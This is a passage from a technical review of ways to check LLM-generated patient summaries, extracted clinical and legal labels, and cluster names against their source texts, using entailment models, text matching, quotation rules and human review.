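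They corrected this by accepting a claim if either the record or the retrieved text entails it. In the example above, a retrieved definition of heart-rate variability would support the fourth claim and lower the violation rate from 0.40 to 0.20. The claim about stress would still fail. In the experiment, the correction lowered the rate for all three models by 0.76 to 0.80 standard deviations of the paired differences, a large effect. Ayadi and colleagues don't give the uncorrected rates, so the drop in percentage points is unknown.

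The correction was necessary, but it makes the comparison between prompts somewhat uneven. A second premise can only lower the violation rate, because it gives each claim another chance to pass, including by false entailment, and summaries from the other prompts had only one chance. Testing the same claims against definitions of unrelated terms would show how much of the drop comes from the extra chance alone. The basic prompt also invites explanations, but any that a model draws from its own knowledge still count as violations. That is correct under a strict standard of support, but part of the gap between prompts therefore depends on where the definitions came from.

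Accepting either source also hides which one supported the claim. A definition can support a general explanation, but a statement about the patient needs support from the record. If a retrieved text says that cramps are common during menstruation, a lenient entailment model might label "You have cramps" as supported even though the record lists no symptoms. Testing claims about the patient against the record alone, and general explanations against both sources, would be safer.

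The premise should contain exactly what the LLM received. If it were the complete record, an LLM could guess a value that was hidden from it and pass whenever the guess was right. Ayadi and colleagues write that they kept the complete record, from before the program hid any fields, as the reference. Their premise uses only non-empty fields, which suggests they used the record with fields hidden, but the description leaves some doubt.

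When source records are missing, many accurate facts in a hospital summary can look unsupported. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, used an LLM to compare discharge summaries from 200 hospital admissions with the earlier notes for the same patients. It found support for only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' summaries, compared with about 65% of the facts in summaries by two LLMs. As a violation rate, the physicians' figure would be 0.81. But the physicians had talked to patients and planned their care after discharge, and the earlier notes contained little of this, so the figure should not be read as the share of facts they invented. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, met the same problem with physicians' accounts of hospital stays, because the physicians had used notes from other wards and clinics that were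 not in the dataset.

### Rules for hedging, disease names and omissions

Ayadi and colleagues used separate measures for problems other than unsupported claims, including misplaced certainty. They treated a record as uncertain if its confidence score was below 0.60 or any field was missing. In summaries of such records, they selected claims containing words like "phase", "ovulation", "trend" or "normal" and flagged those without a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The average share of flagged claims fell from 0.297 with the basic prompt to 0.263 with the rules and 0.248 with rules and definitions. All three models improved at each step.

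An entailment test can easily miss a summary that states an uncertain value as fact. If a record gives the phase as luteal with a confidence score of 0.45, "You are in the luteal phase" repeats the phase field almost word for word. To reject that sentence, the model would have to treat the score as weakening the phase field.

The hedging rule is crude, however, because it treats the whole record as uncertain if one field is missing. It would flag "Your temperature trend is rising" even if the device had measured the trend and only the sleep data were missing. It would also flag "The luteal phase follows ovulation", a definition that needs no hedge. But it would pass "You may be in the luteal phase" even when the record gives another phase, so the entailment test should run alongside it to check whether the record supports hedged claims.

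Another rule checks for unsupported diagnoses. A program trained to recognise disease names searches the summary, ignores negated mentions, and flags the summary if any remaining name is absent from the record. At first, the rule flagged far more summaries written with the stricter prompts. When Ayadi and colleagues read the flagged summaries, nearly all of them mentioned "pregnancy" or "ectopic pregnancy" while explaining fertility or ovulation. With these two terms excluded, the rule flagged no summaries by GPT-4o or Qwen and only five by Phi-4-mini.

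Ayadi and colleagues conclude that the models almost never suggest an unsupported disease, but the evidence does not fully support this because nobody measured how many diagnoses the program misses. The records also contain mostly mild symptoms, such as fatigue, headache and cramps, which are unlikely to prompt an LLM to suggest a disease.

Excluding the two terms also means that the corrected rule no longer flags "You may be pregnant", one of the most consequential unsupported claims a menstrual-health summary could contain. A list of names cannot distinguish this claim from "Pregnancy is most likely around ovulation", because both mention pregnancy. An entailment test can in principle, because it evaluates the whole claim. A better rule would keep "pregnancy" on the list and send each match to the entailment model or a person.

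The omission check runs entailment in reverse, as Dušek and Kasner's does, testing whether the summary entails one hypothesis for each important field. The share of omitted fields fell from 0.219 to 0.130 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.264 to 0.286 for Phi-4-mini. Ayadi and colleagues attribute the rise to Phi-4-mini's style, since it tended to explain a reading in flowing prose, which doesn't entail a statement such as "Resting HR: 71.3". A summary that describes the heart rate as slightly raised omits the number but may still include what the patient needs. A fairer hypothesis would match the level of detail expected of the summary, for example "The summary describes the resting heart rate".

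For tone, Ayadi and colleagues had another LLM rate each summary from reassuring to alarming, with zero as the best score. Their example of bad tone is calling an ambiguous drop in heart-rate variability "completely normal". That description would score near zero, because the scale rewards reassurance even when it is false.

### How splitting changes the text under test

The violation rate also depends on how the evaluator divides the summary into claims. Ayadi and colleagues describe their claims as "precomputed" and don't explain how they obtained them. Researchers usually ask an LLM to rewrite the text as short, independent statements (atomic claims). This helps because a sentence can contain both a supported fact and an unsupported one, which a single verdict can't describe. In the study by Chung and colleagues, clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims from LLM-written summaries, compared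 with 84.7% of whole sentences.

The rewriting can also create claims that are not in the summary. One summary in that study listed several tests, including a transthoracic echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound), and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The splitting LLM paired items from the two lists and produced "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." Orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

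The splitting step can also easily drop conditions. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, cite an answer saying that if a patient's tests are rare, a doctor may recommend a specialist. The splitting LLM turned the condition into a fact, "The tests are rare." This kind of error would also distort the hedging rule, which looks for "may" and "might" in the claims and not in the original sentences, so a careful summary could fail because splitting removed its hedges.

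Huang and colleagues examined 75 claims that an LLM had split from three medical answers by following instructions designed for biographies. They judged 9% of the claims invented and 23% incomplete. They then split 300 answers, which an LLM had rewritten from doctors' replies, and checked the claims against those replies. The share of claims that lacked support was 19% with the biography instructions and 7% with instructions written for medical text, even though the same LLM split the same answers. This 12-percentage-point difference is about twice the gap between the best and worst prompts in the study by Ayadi and colleagues.

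Splitting text into facts can also drop content, which then goes untested. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs split 2,168 clinical notes. For discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60. Experts reviewed a sample of 20 notes and judged only one set of facts complete. They judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, but only 45% of Llama's. The LLMs split some long notes into more than 200 facts and still lost information.

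The violation rate can be too low if the LLM that splits a summary into claims drops some of them. For example, if two of a summary's ten claims are unsupported, the rate is 0.20. If the LLM drops one of the unsupported claims, the rate falls to 1/9, or 0.11.

Some evidence on splitting is more reassuring. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 passages after splitting, but no invented or omitted content. Correcting the problems by hand changed the affected passages' scores by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by only 0.006. In *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which tests answers to biomedical questions, a smaller model invented claims in about 6% of 50 inspected cases. *MedRAGChecker* describes these as the most harmful splitting errors, though they are rare and the entailment model flags them. Flagged inventions still inflate a violation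 rate, because each one counts against a summary that never contained it.

One safeguard is to test each claim against the summary it came from before testing it against the record. Huang and colleagues tried a filter that does this with entailment and also removes duplicates. It discarded a third of the claims in their small sample but raised the share of valid ones only from 72% to 73%. For most labels, it is simpler to avoid splitting. "Replace brake pads" is already a single claim, and a one-sentence description rarely needs more than two or three hypotheses, which a person can check against the original description.

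### No comparison with human judgement

Ayadi and colleagues did not compare any of their measures with the judgement of a clinician or another reader, and they call this the most important gap to fill. Without that comparison, the violation rates are hard to interpret. If the entailment model flags 80% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones, a measured rate of 0.188 means that about 18% of the claims are actually unsupported. If it instead flags 17% of supported claims, the same rate means that only about 3% are.

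Comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the absolute rates, but only if the entailment model makes errors equally often under each prompt. The missing definitions caused false alarms under only one prompt, so this condition failed at least once. The rules also required the LLMs to preserve explicit trends and details of the phase, which probably kept the summaries closer to the record's wording. Since entailment models tend to favour summaries that share words with the source, some of the improvement from 0.242 to 0.188 could come from phrasing.

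Training a model on medical text doesn't guarantee that it will agree with doctors. *MedCite* (2025) tested how well another model trained on MedNLI judges whether medical papers support the statements that cite them. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Doctors agreed with one another at 0.83 on whether a statement had support and 0.66 on individual citations. The model agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.19. Research papers are harder premises than a list of readings, so the model used by Ayadi and colleagues may do better, but its accuracy on MedNLI-style sentences can't show how well it would agree with doctors.

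Larger models also need checking. Munnangi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether clinical notes supported extracted facts, and compared 1,036 of its verdicts with experts' labels. It accepted 96.1% of the supported facts but flagged only 64.7% of the unsupported ones, a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Used on a set of summaries, it would make them look more faithful than they were.

In Chung and colleagues' study, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. They had to search long hospital records, whereas the menstrual-health records have at most about a dozen fields. Even at that pace, one person could label 200 claims in about eight hours. The sample should cover every model and prompt, because an average false-alarm rate would hide errors specific to one model or prompt.

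## Checking extracted labels by matching them against the source text

Extracted labels often reuse the record's own words, so a program can search the record for them before anyone runs an NLI model. This search is a heuristic rule, like the E2E script for restaurant facts or the disease-name and hedge-word checks on patient summaries. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (Noroozizadeh and Weiss, 2025) used such a search to audit clinical events that LLMs had extracted from published case reports of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The search found 1,352 of the 1,517 events in the reports, and a manual review of the other 165 found no hallucinations.

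### How the sepsis audit matched events

Noroozizadeh and Weiss built a corpus of 2,139 reports by having LLMs list the clinical findings in each report with their times, in hours from admission. From "three-day history of fever", for example, the LLMs should extract a fever that began at −72 hours. The audit used ten reports and the events that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from them.

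The matching program first removed phrases that the prompt had led the LLMs to add, such as "history of" and "treated with". It then accepted an event if the report contained the remaining text in any of three forms:

1. the exact string
2. the same words in the same order within one sentence, possibly with other words between them
3. the same words in any order, anywhere in the report

The 165 unmatched events needed a person because the LLMs had legitimately changed the wording. One event was "PET/CT" where the report had "positron emission tomography/computed tomography", and another was "clinical deterioration" where the report had "deteriorated clinically", which shares no complete word with it. The prompt also required the LLMs to split conjunctions, so "metastases in liver and pancreas" should become "metastasis in liver" and "metastasis in pancreas", and the singular "metastasis"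 may not appear in the report. A list of abbreviations and a program that reduces words to their stems could match many of these. Other events required a person to read the report, such as a decision to stop a drug when the report contained the reason in one place and a later statement that several drugs had been stopped.

The share of unmatched events was 14.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4% for Llama. The reviewers found support for all of these events, so the share reflects how freely each model rephrased the source text rather than how often it hallucinated.

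The result of zero hallucinations is weaker than it looks, because nobody read the 1,352 matched events. The second and third forms of matching are lenient, although Noroozizadeh and Weiss call their matching conservative. Under the second, the turbine record "Replacement of the degraded pads of the main brake disc of the drive train" would support the label "Degraded drive train", since those three words occur in that order. Under any of the three, "pneumonia" would match a report containing "no evidence of pneumonia". Once "treated with" is removed, "treated with penicillin" would match a report that mentions penicillin only as an allergy. The audit is good evidence that the two models rarely invented findings from nothing in these ten reports, but it can't show that every matched event happened to the patient. Reading a random sample of the matched events as well would have tested this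 with little extra work.

### Quotations and allowed values

Matching is easier when the LLM must supply a supporting quotation with each label. The program then searches the source text for the quotation, so the label itself can use different words. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) applied this rule to traits such as light tolerance and toxicity, which an LLM extracted from Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 plant and animal species. Of 10.8 million possible values, the LLM abstained on 37.5%, and the quotation rule rejected another 9.5%.

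Wang also used an allowed-value rule, which required each category to come from a fixed list and each number to lie within set limits, such as −10 to 30 °C for minimum temperature. This rule rejected only 0.09% of the values, probably because the prompt had already summarised the lists for the LLM. Allowed values keep a dataset consistent, but they are a poor test of whether the source supports a label. For example, "full sun" can be on the list and still be wrong for a plant whose description recommends shade.

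An exact search for quotations can report correct ones as missing. Every stored row should have passed the quotation rule, but a later check of 5.4 million rows found the quotation word for word in only 90.1%. Formatting differences can cause such failures. For instance, Wang's descriptions are in JSON, which puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a text, so a correct quotation may not match the stored characters.

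The usual remedy is to normalise both texts before comparing them. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs answer clinical questions from practice guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. They accepted quotations that matched exactly, differed only in case, symbols or formatting, or had an ellipsis in the middle. But a program that removes all punctuation will treat "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" as the same string. An ellipsis can also hide words that matter, as when "Patients should not, in most cases, stop treatment" becomes "Patients should … stop treatment". A safer program would keep decimal points and minus signs, and restore the omitted words before anyone judges whether the quotation supports the label.

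### Numbers, dates and references

The matching step should compare numbers as quantities, with a stated tolerance for rounding. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write claims from economic and social statistics and used two LLMs to check them. One checker, Llama 3.3 70B, often called claims false for any rounding until Devasier and colleagues changed the prompt to allow minor rounding. Most of the other checker's "false" verdicts were also due to rounding.

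A rule can handle this more predictably by converting both values to the same unit, rounding the record's value to the label's precision and comparing the results. If a booking cost 1,078.84 dollars, "1,079" passes and "1,097" fails. Similarly, "March 2021" passes for a record dated 14 March 2021. If the record has named fields, the program should compare the label only with the relevant field, because one of the many numbers in a long record may match by accident.

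Matching numbers is not enough to check a label that describes a change or a ranking. Devasier and colleagues turned true claims into false ones by altering values, ranks and durations, and by reversing directions, for example from "increased" to "decreased". A reversed claim can keep every number intact, so the program has to work out from the record whether the later value is higher.

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, checked whether the references that an LLM extracted from Italian tax judgments appeared in those judgments. For laws and court decisions, their program accepted a reference if its normalised text appeared in the judgment, or if a parser gave it the same standard identifier as a reference in the judgment. If both tests failed, the program searched for the reference's number and then for its year within 100 characters of the number. Legal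 principles, such as proportionality, have no number, so the program accepted them only if they matched the text and were on an expert-compiled list of 182 principles.

Experts examined 264 extracted references from 50 judgments. The program removed 29 of the 31 they considered hallucinated and 7 of the 233 valid ones, a balanced accuracy of about 95%. The two it missed were invented court decisions with the wrong court but a number and year that appeared together in the judgment. Comparing the court as well would probably have caught them. Twelve of the 31 were phrases that appeared in the judgment but were not legal principles, so a text search alone would have accepted them.

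### A genuine quotation for an unsupported label

Work on privacy labels for software shows that a label can be wrong even when the quotation given for it appears in the source. *A Solution toward Transparent and Practical AI Regulation* (Si, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents Repo2Label, a system in which an LLM reads the files of an open-source AI application and fills in fields such as the underlying model, data retention and the right to erasure. The LLM has to quote the part of the file that supports each answer. If a string search doesn't find the quotation, the system tells the LLM that it was absent and asks for the label again. After more than three failures, the system enters "N/A".

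With GPT-4o and no examples in the prompt, this step raised precision (the share of extracted labels that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.81 and recall (the share of correct labels that the system extracted) from 0.84 to 0.88. With GPT-4 Turbo, precision rose only from 0.64 to 0.68. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from basic facts, such as the name of the underlying model, which a file may state outright. On data rights, which usually require interpretation, precision stayed at 0.76 and recall fell slightly.

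The system never tests whether the quotation supports the label. Si and colleagues define one field as the right to lodge a complaint with a supervisory authority. In their example of a file that earns a "Yes", users are invited to click a "Flag" button if they get inappropriate answers, and the developers will use the reports to improve their moderation tool. The quoted text is genuine, but a button that sends feedback to the developers doesn't give users a right to complain to an authority. People chose this answer for the benchmark, so the reported precision depends on a lenient reading of some fields.

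LLMs made a similar mistake on the protection of minors. When the prompt included an example of that field, they applied the label to every file that dealt with sexual content. Such files would provide plenty of genuine quotations to accompany a wrong label. The repair step may even encourage this error, because it requires only a reference that exists, so the LLM can keep the wrong label and cite another passage. A better loop would test the label against each new quotation and let the LLM withdraw the label.

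Zhang and colleagues first confirmed that a quotation was genuine, then had an LLM judge decide whether it supported every point of the claim. They validated the judge against people. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

Most failures were partial. For Claude Opus 5, the quotations supported at least part of 97.7% of the claims. When Zhang and colleagues searched for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the failed claims were therefore faithful to the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little to support them fully. A label that fails against its quotation should be tested again, against the whole record, before anyone calls it a hallucination.

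The gap is probably smaller for short labels, because a trait value contains one small claim, while a sentence in a clinical answer may contain several. Wang audited 100 rows and found that the quotation supported the value in all of them, which puts the true rate above about 96%. That sample excluded toxicity, physical hazards and legal trade status, where an error would do the most harm, but Wang reviewed those traits separately and accepted all 50 sampled rows.

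### Which errors a text search can reach

*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors LLMs made on different types of field when filling in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The best model, which had 20 billion parameters and ran on a personal computer, got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right. Its errors on these fields were mostly omissions or formatting faults, such as not splitting a three-dimensional measurement into three fields. Li and colleagues judge that rules can detect most of these errors, but they don't report how many their own rules caught.

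Accuracy was lower for categories (77.3%) and free text (80.0%). The model mishandled negation, failed to map synonyms to the right category, or left findings out. These errors look like correct answers. For example, if a report says "no nodule on the left ovary" and the LLM enters "present", the value is on the allowed list and the words "nodule on the left ovary" are in the report.

Dates and numbers made up only 8 of the 185 fields, so the errors that rules handle best were a small part of the total. (With 157 categorical fields, the accuracies by type should give about 78% overall, but Li and colleagues report 86.0%, so they probably averaged the figures differently.) A research assistant who did the same work by hand reached 98.4%. The assistant's mistakes were mainly in data entry, again including unsplit measurements, so format rules would help people too.

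In *ConstructCIE*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguished invented text from real text that was the wrong choice. They had LLMs extract the causes of 530 construction accidents from official reports, along with the words describing each cause. In one report, workers rode in the back of a van without seats or safety belts, and loose tools struck one of them. Experts listed the missing seats and belts under protective equipment and "unsecured work tools" under work equipment. An LLM could instead pick the waterproofing job the workers had just finished as the equipment problem, or put the tools under protective equipment, and a search of the report would find the words in both cases.

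The following table gives each kind of error as a percentage of each model's errors, so it doesn't show how often the models made errors. The LLMs extracted the causes either all at once or one factor at a time.

| Model and method | Text absent from report | Wrong text chosen | Right text, wrong factor | Too much or too little text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one factor at a time | 87.4 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
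| Llama 3.2 3B, all together | 28.8 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all together | 14.9 | 33.3 | 7.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, all together | 2.4 | 49.6 | 6.3 | 41.7 |

For the smallest model, a text search would catch most errors under one method and fewer than a third under the other. For Qwen3.5 27B, the strongest model overall, it would catch about one error in forty. Many of the choices counted as wrong were probably real mistakes, because two experts working independently agreed closely on what to select (an F1 of 0.94). Some may be defensible, though, because Nguyen and colleagues counted anything that didn't exactly match the experts' selection as an error. As extraction models improve, a search for invented text is likely to find a shrinking share of their errors.

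### A combined procedure

A sensible procedure uses rules to check numbers and identifiers precisely, since an NLI model may miss a changed digit. It also uses an NLI model to recognise paraphrases, since rules can't account for meaning. None of these studies tested the whole sequence below, though Zhang and colleagues tested something close to it, with an LLM judge in place of the NLI model.

1. Rules check the format, the allowed values, and any numbers, dates and references. A label that fails goes back to the LLM for correction or to a person, since some failures are false alarms.
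2. A text search looks for the quotation or, if there is none, for the label's words. If it finds them, it passes on the surrounding sentences as well. An invented quotation counts against the label, but a genuine one doesn't settle the matter.
3. An NLI model tests the label, written as a sentence that includes the field's meaning. The premise is the passage from the search. If there was no match, or if the passage doesn't entail the label, the model tests the label against the rest of the record.
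4. People read the labels that the NLI model rejects, any on which the rules and the model disagree, and a random sample of those that passed everything.

The turbine record shows why the NLI model should test matched labels too. "Degraded drive train" passes a strict word search, but the model should reject it because only the pads were degraded. A good NLI model would also accept "Replace brake pads", which fails the search because the record has "Replacement". In the sepsis audit, using NLI only on the 165 unmatched events would have saved some reading but left the other 1,352 as uncertain as before.

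For the privacy label, the hypothesis in step 3 should be "Users can complain to a supervisory authority", not "The file mentions a button for reporting answers". If an LLM classified the loose tools under protective equipment, the hypothesis should be "Unsecured work tools were a problem with protective equipment", not "There were unsecured work tools".

### Errors that pass every stage

Wrong times are the clearest example of an error that text matching can miss. Noroozizadeh and Weiss consider them the main failure in their task, ahead of invented findings. On 40 reports that clinicians had annotated, the median time error among matched events was 16 hours for DeepSeek-R1 and 24 hours for Llama 3.3 70B. If a fever began 72 hours before admission and the LLM enters 24, the word "fever" still matches, and "The patient had a fever" is still entailed. Searching the report for "72" wouldn't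 work either, because the report gives the time as "three-day history". The program would have to calculate the time from the text, which is difficult when one event's time depends on another's.

The NLI model can also accept a label for a finding that the source negates if, like the word search, it relies on shared vocabulary. Checking a random sample of accepted labels may reveal such errors, but it won't catch them all.

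Some labels pass because the record supports them, even though they are useless for their purpose. After Piccioli and colleagues removed the hallucinated references, experts considered only about 73% of the remaining ones relevant to the legal issue in question. Most of the irrelevant ones did appear in the judgment. The reference check didn't cover the reasons the LLM gave for citing a source, and experts judged about one in five of those reasons unfaithful.

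Text matching also misses errors in the source record. Another LLM wrote the species descriptions that Wang used, so a trait can be backed by an exact quotation and still be false.

The procedure also misses omissions, because a missing label gives it nothing to test. If the fields are fixed, one can write a hypothesis for each empty field, such as "The report describes a nodule on the left ovary", and send any that the record entails to a person. An open list of events has no fixed set of hypotheses to test. Comparing the extracted events with a person's list is an imperfect substitute, because people also differ in what they include. When two clinicians independently annotated five sepsis reports, only 68% of the events in one list had a match in the other.

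## Checking names given to groups of documents

Companies and researchers often use a program to sort thousands of texts into clusters of similar ones, then have an LLM name each cluster. Each name is a label whose source record is the whole cluster. It is harder to test than a label for one record, because no single document has to entail it and different documents may support different parts of it.

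Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*, gives an example with three complaints about an app. One user reports that the app crashes when they open the camera, another that it freezes on the loading screen after the last update, and a third that it closes by itself when they try to log in. The LLM named the group "Complaints about the mobile app crashing on Android after the latest security update." None of the users mentions Android or a security update, and only one mentions an update at all.

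### From a name to a share of members

A group's name, like any category name, has to be rewritten as a sentence before a model can test it. The sentence should be about one document, for example "The writer's app crashes on Android".

Testing each document separately gives the share of members that support the name, and testing each part of the name separately shows which part is wrong. Joining all the documents into one premise would be a mistake even if the model could read that much text at once. If one user among 500 reported a crash on Android, the joined premise would entail that some users' apps crash on Android, and the name would pass. The verdicts below are based on a plain reading of the three complaints, with freezing treated as different from crashing.

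| Statement about one complaint | Camera | Loading screen | Login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint is about an app. | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| The app crashes. | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| The problem followed an update. | No | Yes | No | 1/3 |
| The update was a security update. | No | No | No | 0/3 |
| The writer uses Android. | No | No | No | 0/3 |

No complaint supports the whole name, but averaging the five shares would give 40% and hide this. The parts also have to be tested together. "The app crashes" holds for two complaints, and "The problem followed an update" holds for one. "The app crashes after an update" holds for none, because the user who mentions the update describes freezing.

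The table also helps distinguish a bad name from a bad group. If one statement fails for most documents, the name is probably wrong. If one document fails nearly every statement, the program may have put it in the wrong group. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) treats low relevance between a topic and its documents as a sign of hallucinated assignments, but a hallucinated name on a sound group would also lower relevance.

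A name containing "and" may need to be reworded with "or" before it is tested against each document. In another of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples, two customers want to book train travel and a third wants to cancel a ticket. The LLM's name mentioned only booking, and Diaz-Rodriguez suggests "booking and cancelling train tickets" instead. That name is better, but a literal test would reject it for all three customers because none of them wants to do both. The sentence to test is "The customer wants to book or cancel a train ticket". An NLI model that reads one message at a time might still reject this sentence for the third message, which mentions a ticket but not a train. People would infer the train from the neighbouring messages, which the model doesn't see.

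Some names can't be tested on single documents. For example, "Growing frustration with updates" describes a trend, so testing it requires counting the frustrated users in each period.

As with the violation rates for patient summaries, the model's errors distort the shares, and testing more documents doesn't correct this. With the error rates from the worked example at the start, a true share of p would give a measured share of about 0.2 + 0.7p. A detail like "on Android" that no document in the group supports would appear to hold for 20% of them, and a name that every document supports would appear to hold for 90%.

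### Names that also fit outsiders

A name can pass the check against every document in a group and still be useless. Diaz-Rodriguez describes messages from three bank customers who want to block or replace a lost or stolen card. An LLM named the group "Questions about using the banking service." The name fits all three messages, but it would fit almost any other message to the bank.

Repeated names are an obvious sign that the labels don't distinguish the groups. In *Can We Unmask the Underground?*, Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026) had an LLM name groups of users on cybercrime forums. Among the ten smallest groups on one forum, the LLM named two "Dark Market" and two others "Bitcoin Forum". Both names may be accurate, but an analyst can't use either to tell apart the two groups that share it.

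Detecting this requires testing the name on documents outside the group as well. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early system that does so. An LLM, GPT-3, read five texts from inside the group and five from outside and proposed descriptions such as "is military-related". The system cut off each proposal at the first comma or full stop, so that it made one claim about one text. A second model, the verifier, then compared pairs of texts. For a description s, an inside text x₁ and an outside text x₀, the score is

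h(x₁, x₀) = ½ × [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

where V is 1 if the verifier answers "yes" when asked whether the first text fits s more than the second, and 0 otherwise. The verifier sees each pair in both orders. The score is 1 if it favours the inside text both times, 0 if it favours the outside text both times, and ½ if it gives the same answer in both orders. Zhong and colleagues averaged the score over 400 random pairs, so a description that fits both sides equally well gets about 0.5.

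An entailment model judges one text at a time, but it can produce a similar score. Let p be the share of inside texts that support the name and q the share of outside texts that do. If V is 1 only when the first text supports the name and the second doesn't, the average score works out as ½ × (1 + p − q). Here are some invented figures for a group of crash reports within a larger set of complaints about the same app:

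| Statement tested | Inside (p) | Outside (q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer complains about the app. | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| The app crashes or freezes. | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| The app crashes or freezes after an update. | 30% | 0% | 0.65 |
| The app crashes or freezes on Android. | 4% | 0% | 0.52 |

The best name gets the highest score, but the score is a poor test of support. The third name scores higher than the first, although only 30% of the documents in the group support the third and all of them support the first. The first name, which is true but too general, also scores nearly the same as the last, which almost none of the documents support. Anyone using this method should therefore report p and q separately, and require a high p before considering the difference.

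Another weakness of the original verifier is that it compares texts instead of judging each one individually. Given a complaint about a crash and one about billing, it could easily choose the first as the better match for "crashes on Android", even if the writer never mentions Android. Zhong and colleagues didn't test for this, but it follows from the wording of the question.

The verifier improved the descriptions. Each system could offer five descriptions for each of 54 classification tasks where people had already described the target class. A smaller GPT-3 without extra training produced a description close to the human one in 4 tasks, and in 17 when the verifier chose among its proposals. Training the LLM to propose descriptions raised this to 33, and a larger LLM reached 41.

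Zhong and colleagues also tried the system on ten clusters of sentences from Wikipedia. One of the authors read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five. Based on crowd workers' judgements, the system's descriptions scored 0.80 on average and the author's scored 0.77. This is weak evidence that the system matches an expert, because there were only ten clusters and a person chose the system's best answer. The verifier's scores were well below 1 even for the human descriptions, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that it might not yet be good enough for automatic evaluation.

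### Letting the description decide who belongs

Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, reversed the usual order by having an LLM propose 30 to 50 descriptions and then forming the groups from them. A second model, the assigner, judges whether each description is true of each text. Its prompt ends with an instruction to answer "No" when uncertain, so a neutral text should fail. The answers form a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each text and a column for each description.

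The system then chooses a fixed number of descriptions so that each text belongs to about one group. It adds a penalty of 1 point for each text that fits none of the chosen descriptions, and usually half a point for each extra group that a text belongs to. It searches for the selection with the lowest total penalty.

Wang and colleagues want each description to be true of its members and false of other texts, but this penalty doesn't guarantee the second condition. Suppose there are 100 texts and the system must choose eight descriptions. One description that fits all 100, plus seven that fit two different texts each, would have a penalty of 7 points. Eight specific descriptions that leave out 34 texts and cover six of the others twice would have a penalty of 37. The system therefore depends on the first LLM not proposing descriptions that fit every text.

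Across 12 collections of texts, such as customer complaints and debate arguments, the chosen descriptions covered 66% of the texts, and 60% of the texts belonged to exactly one group. Wang and colleagues call the low coverage a key limitation, but argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into a group whose description doesn't fit. Their argument seems right for anyone who wants group names that the texts support.

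They also showed crowd workers a text with two descriptions, one from its own group and one from another. The workers chose the right description 80% of the time, compared with 71% and 56% when they were given keyword lists from two older clustering methods instead. Guessing would give 50%. This test can't detect an invented detail, because a reader choosing between "crashes on Android" and "wants a refund" for a crash report that never mentions Android would still pick the first.

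The assigner's own mistakes are also hard to detect by rerunning the same model. If it wrongly accepted a text into a group, it would accept it again when used as a test, so a different model or a person has to do the checking.

### What current LLM judges add

The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and the assigner was usually Flan-T5-XL. These are older models, and researchers now tend to use general-purpose LLMs for both jobs. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to test descriptions of groups of requests people had sent to chatbots. The model scores the percentage of a description's information that a request in the group supports.

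Their method, COMPREHEND, pairs similar requests, has an LLM describe only what both requests have in common, and then pairs the descriptions in the same way until one is left. They compared it with EvalTree, which forms the groups first and names them afterwards, and with a version of EvalTree that they told to write longer names. For each description, they tested two randomly chosen members and the most similar request from outside the group. These are the average results for 256 requests:

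| | EvalTree | EvalTree, longer names | COMPREHEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per description | 5.7 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Description supported by members (%) | 36.3 | 29.9 | 55.9 |
| Same, for the less supportive of the two members (%) | 22.6 | 17.6 | 41.7 |
| Members' important content kept (%) | 22.9 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| Support from members minus support from outsider (points) | 13.0 | 17.3 | 32.5 |

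Asking for longer names made EvalTree's names more informative but less supported. COMPREHEND improved both informativeness and support, so longer names need not be less faithful if the LLM is allowed to include only what the texts share. COMPREHEND's lead may be partly due to a difference in what the methods describe, since EvalTree names the skill a request calls for, which the request may not state.

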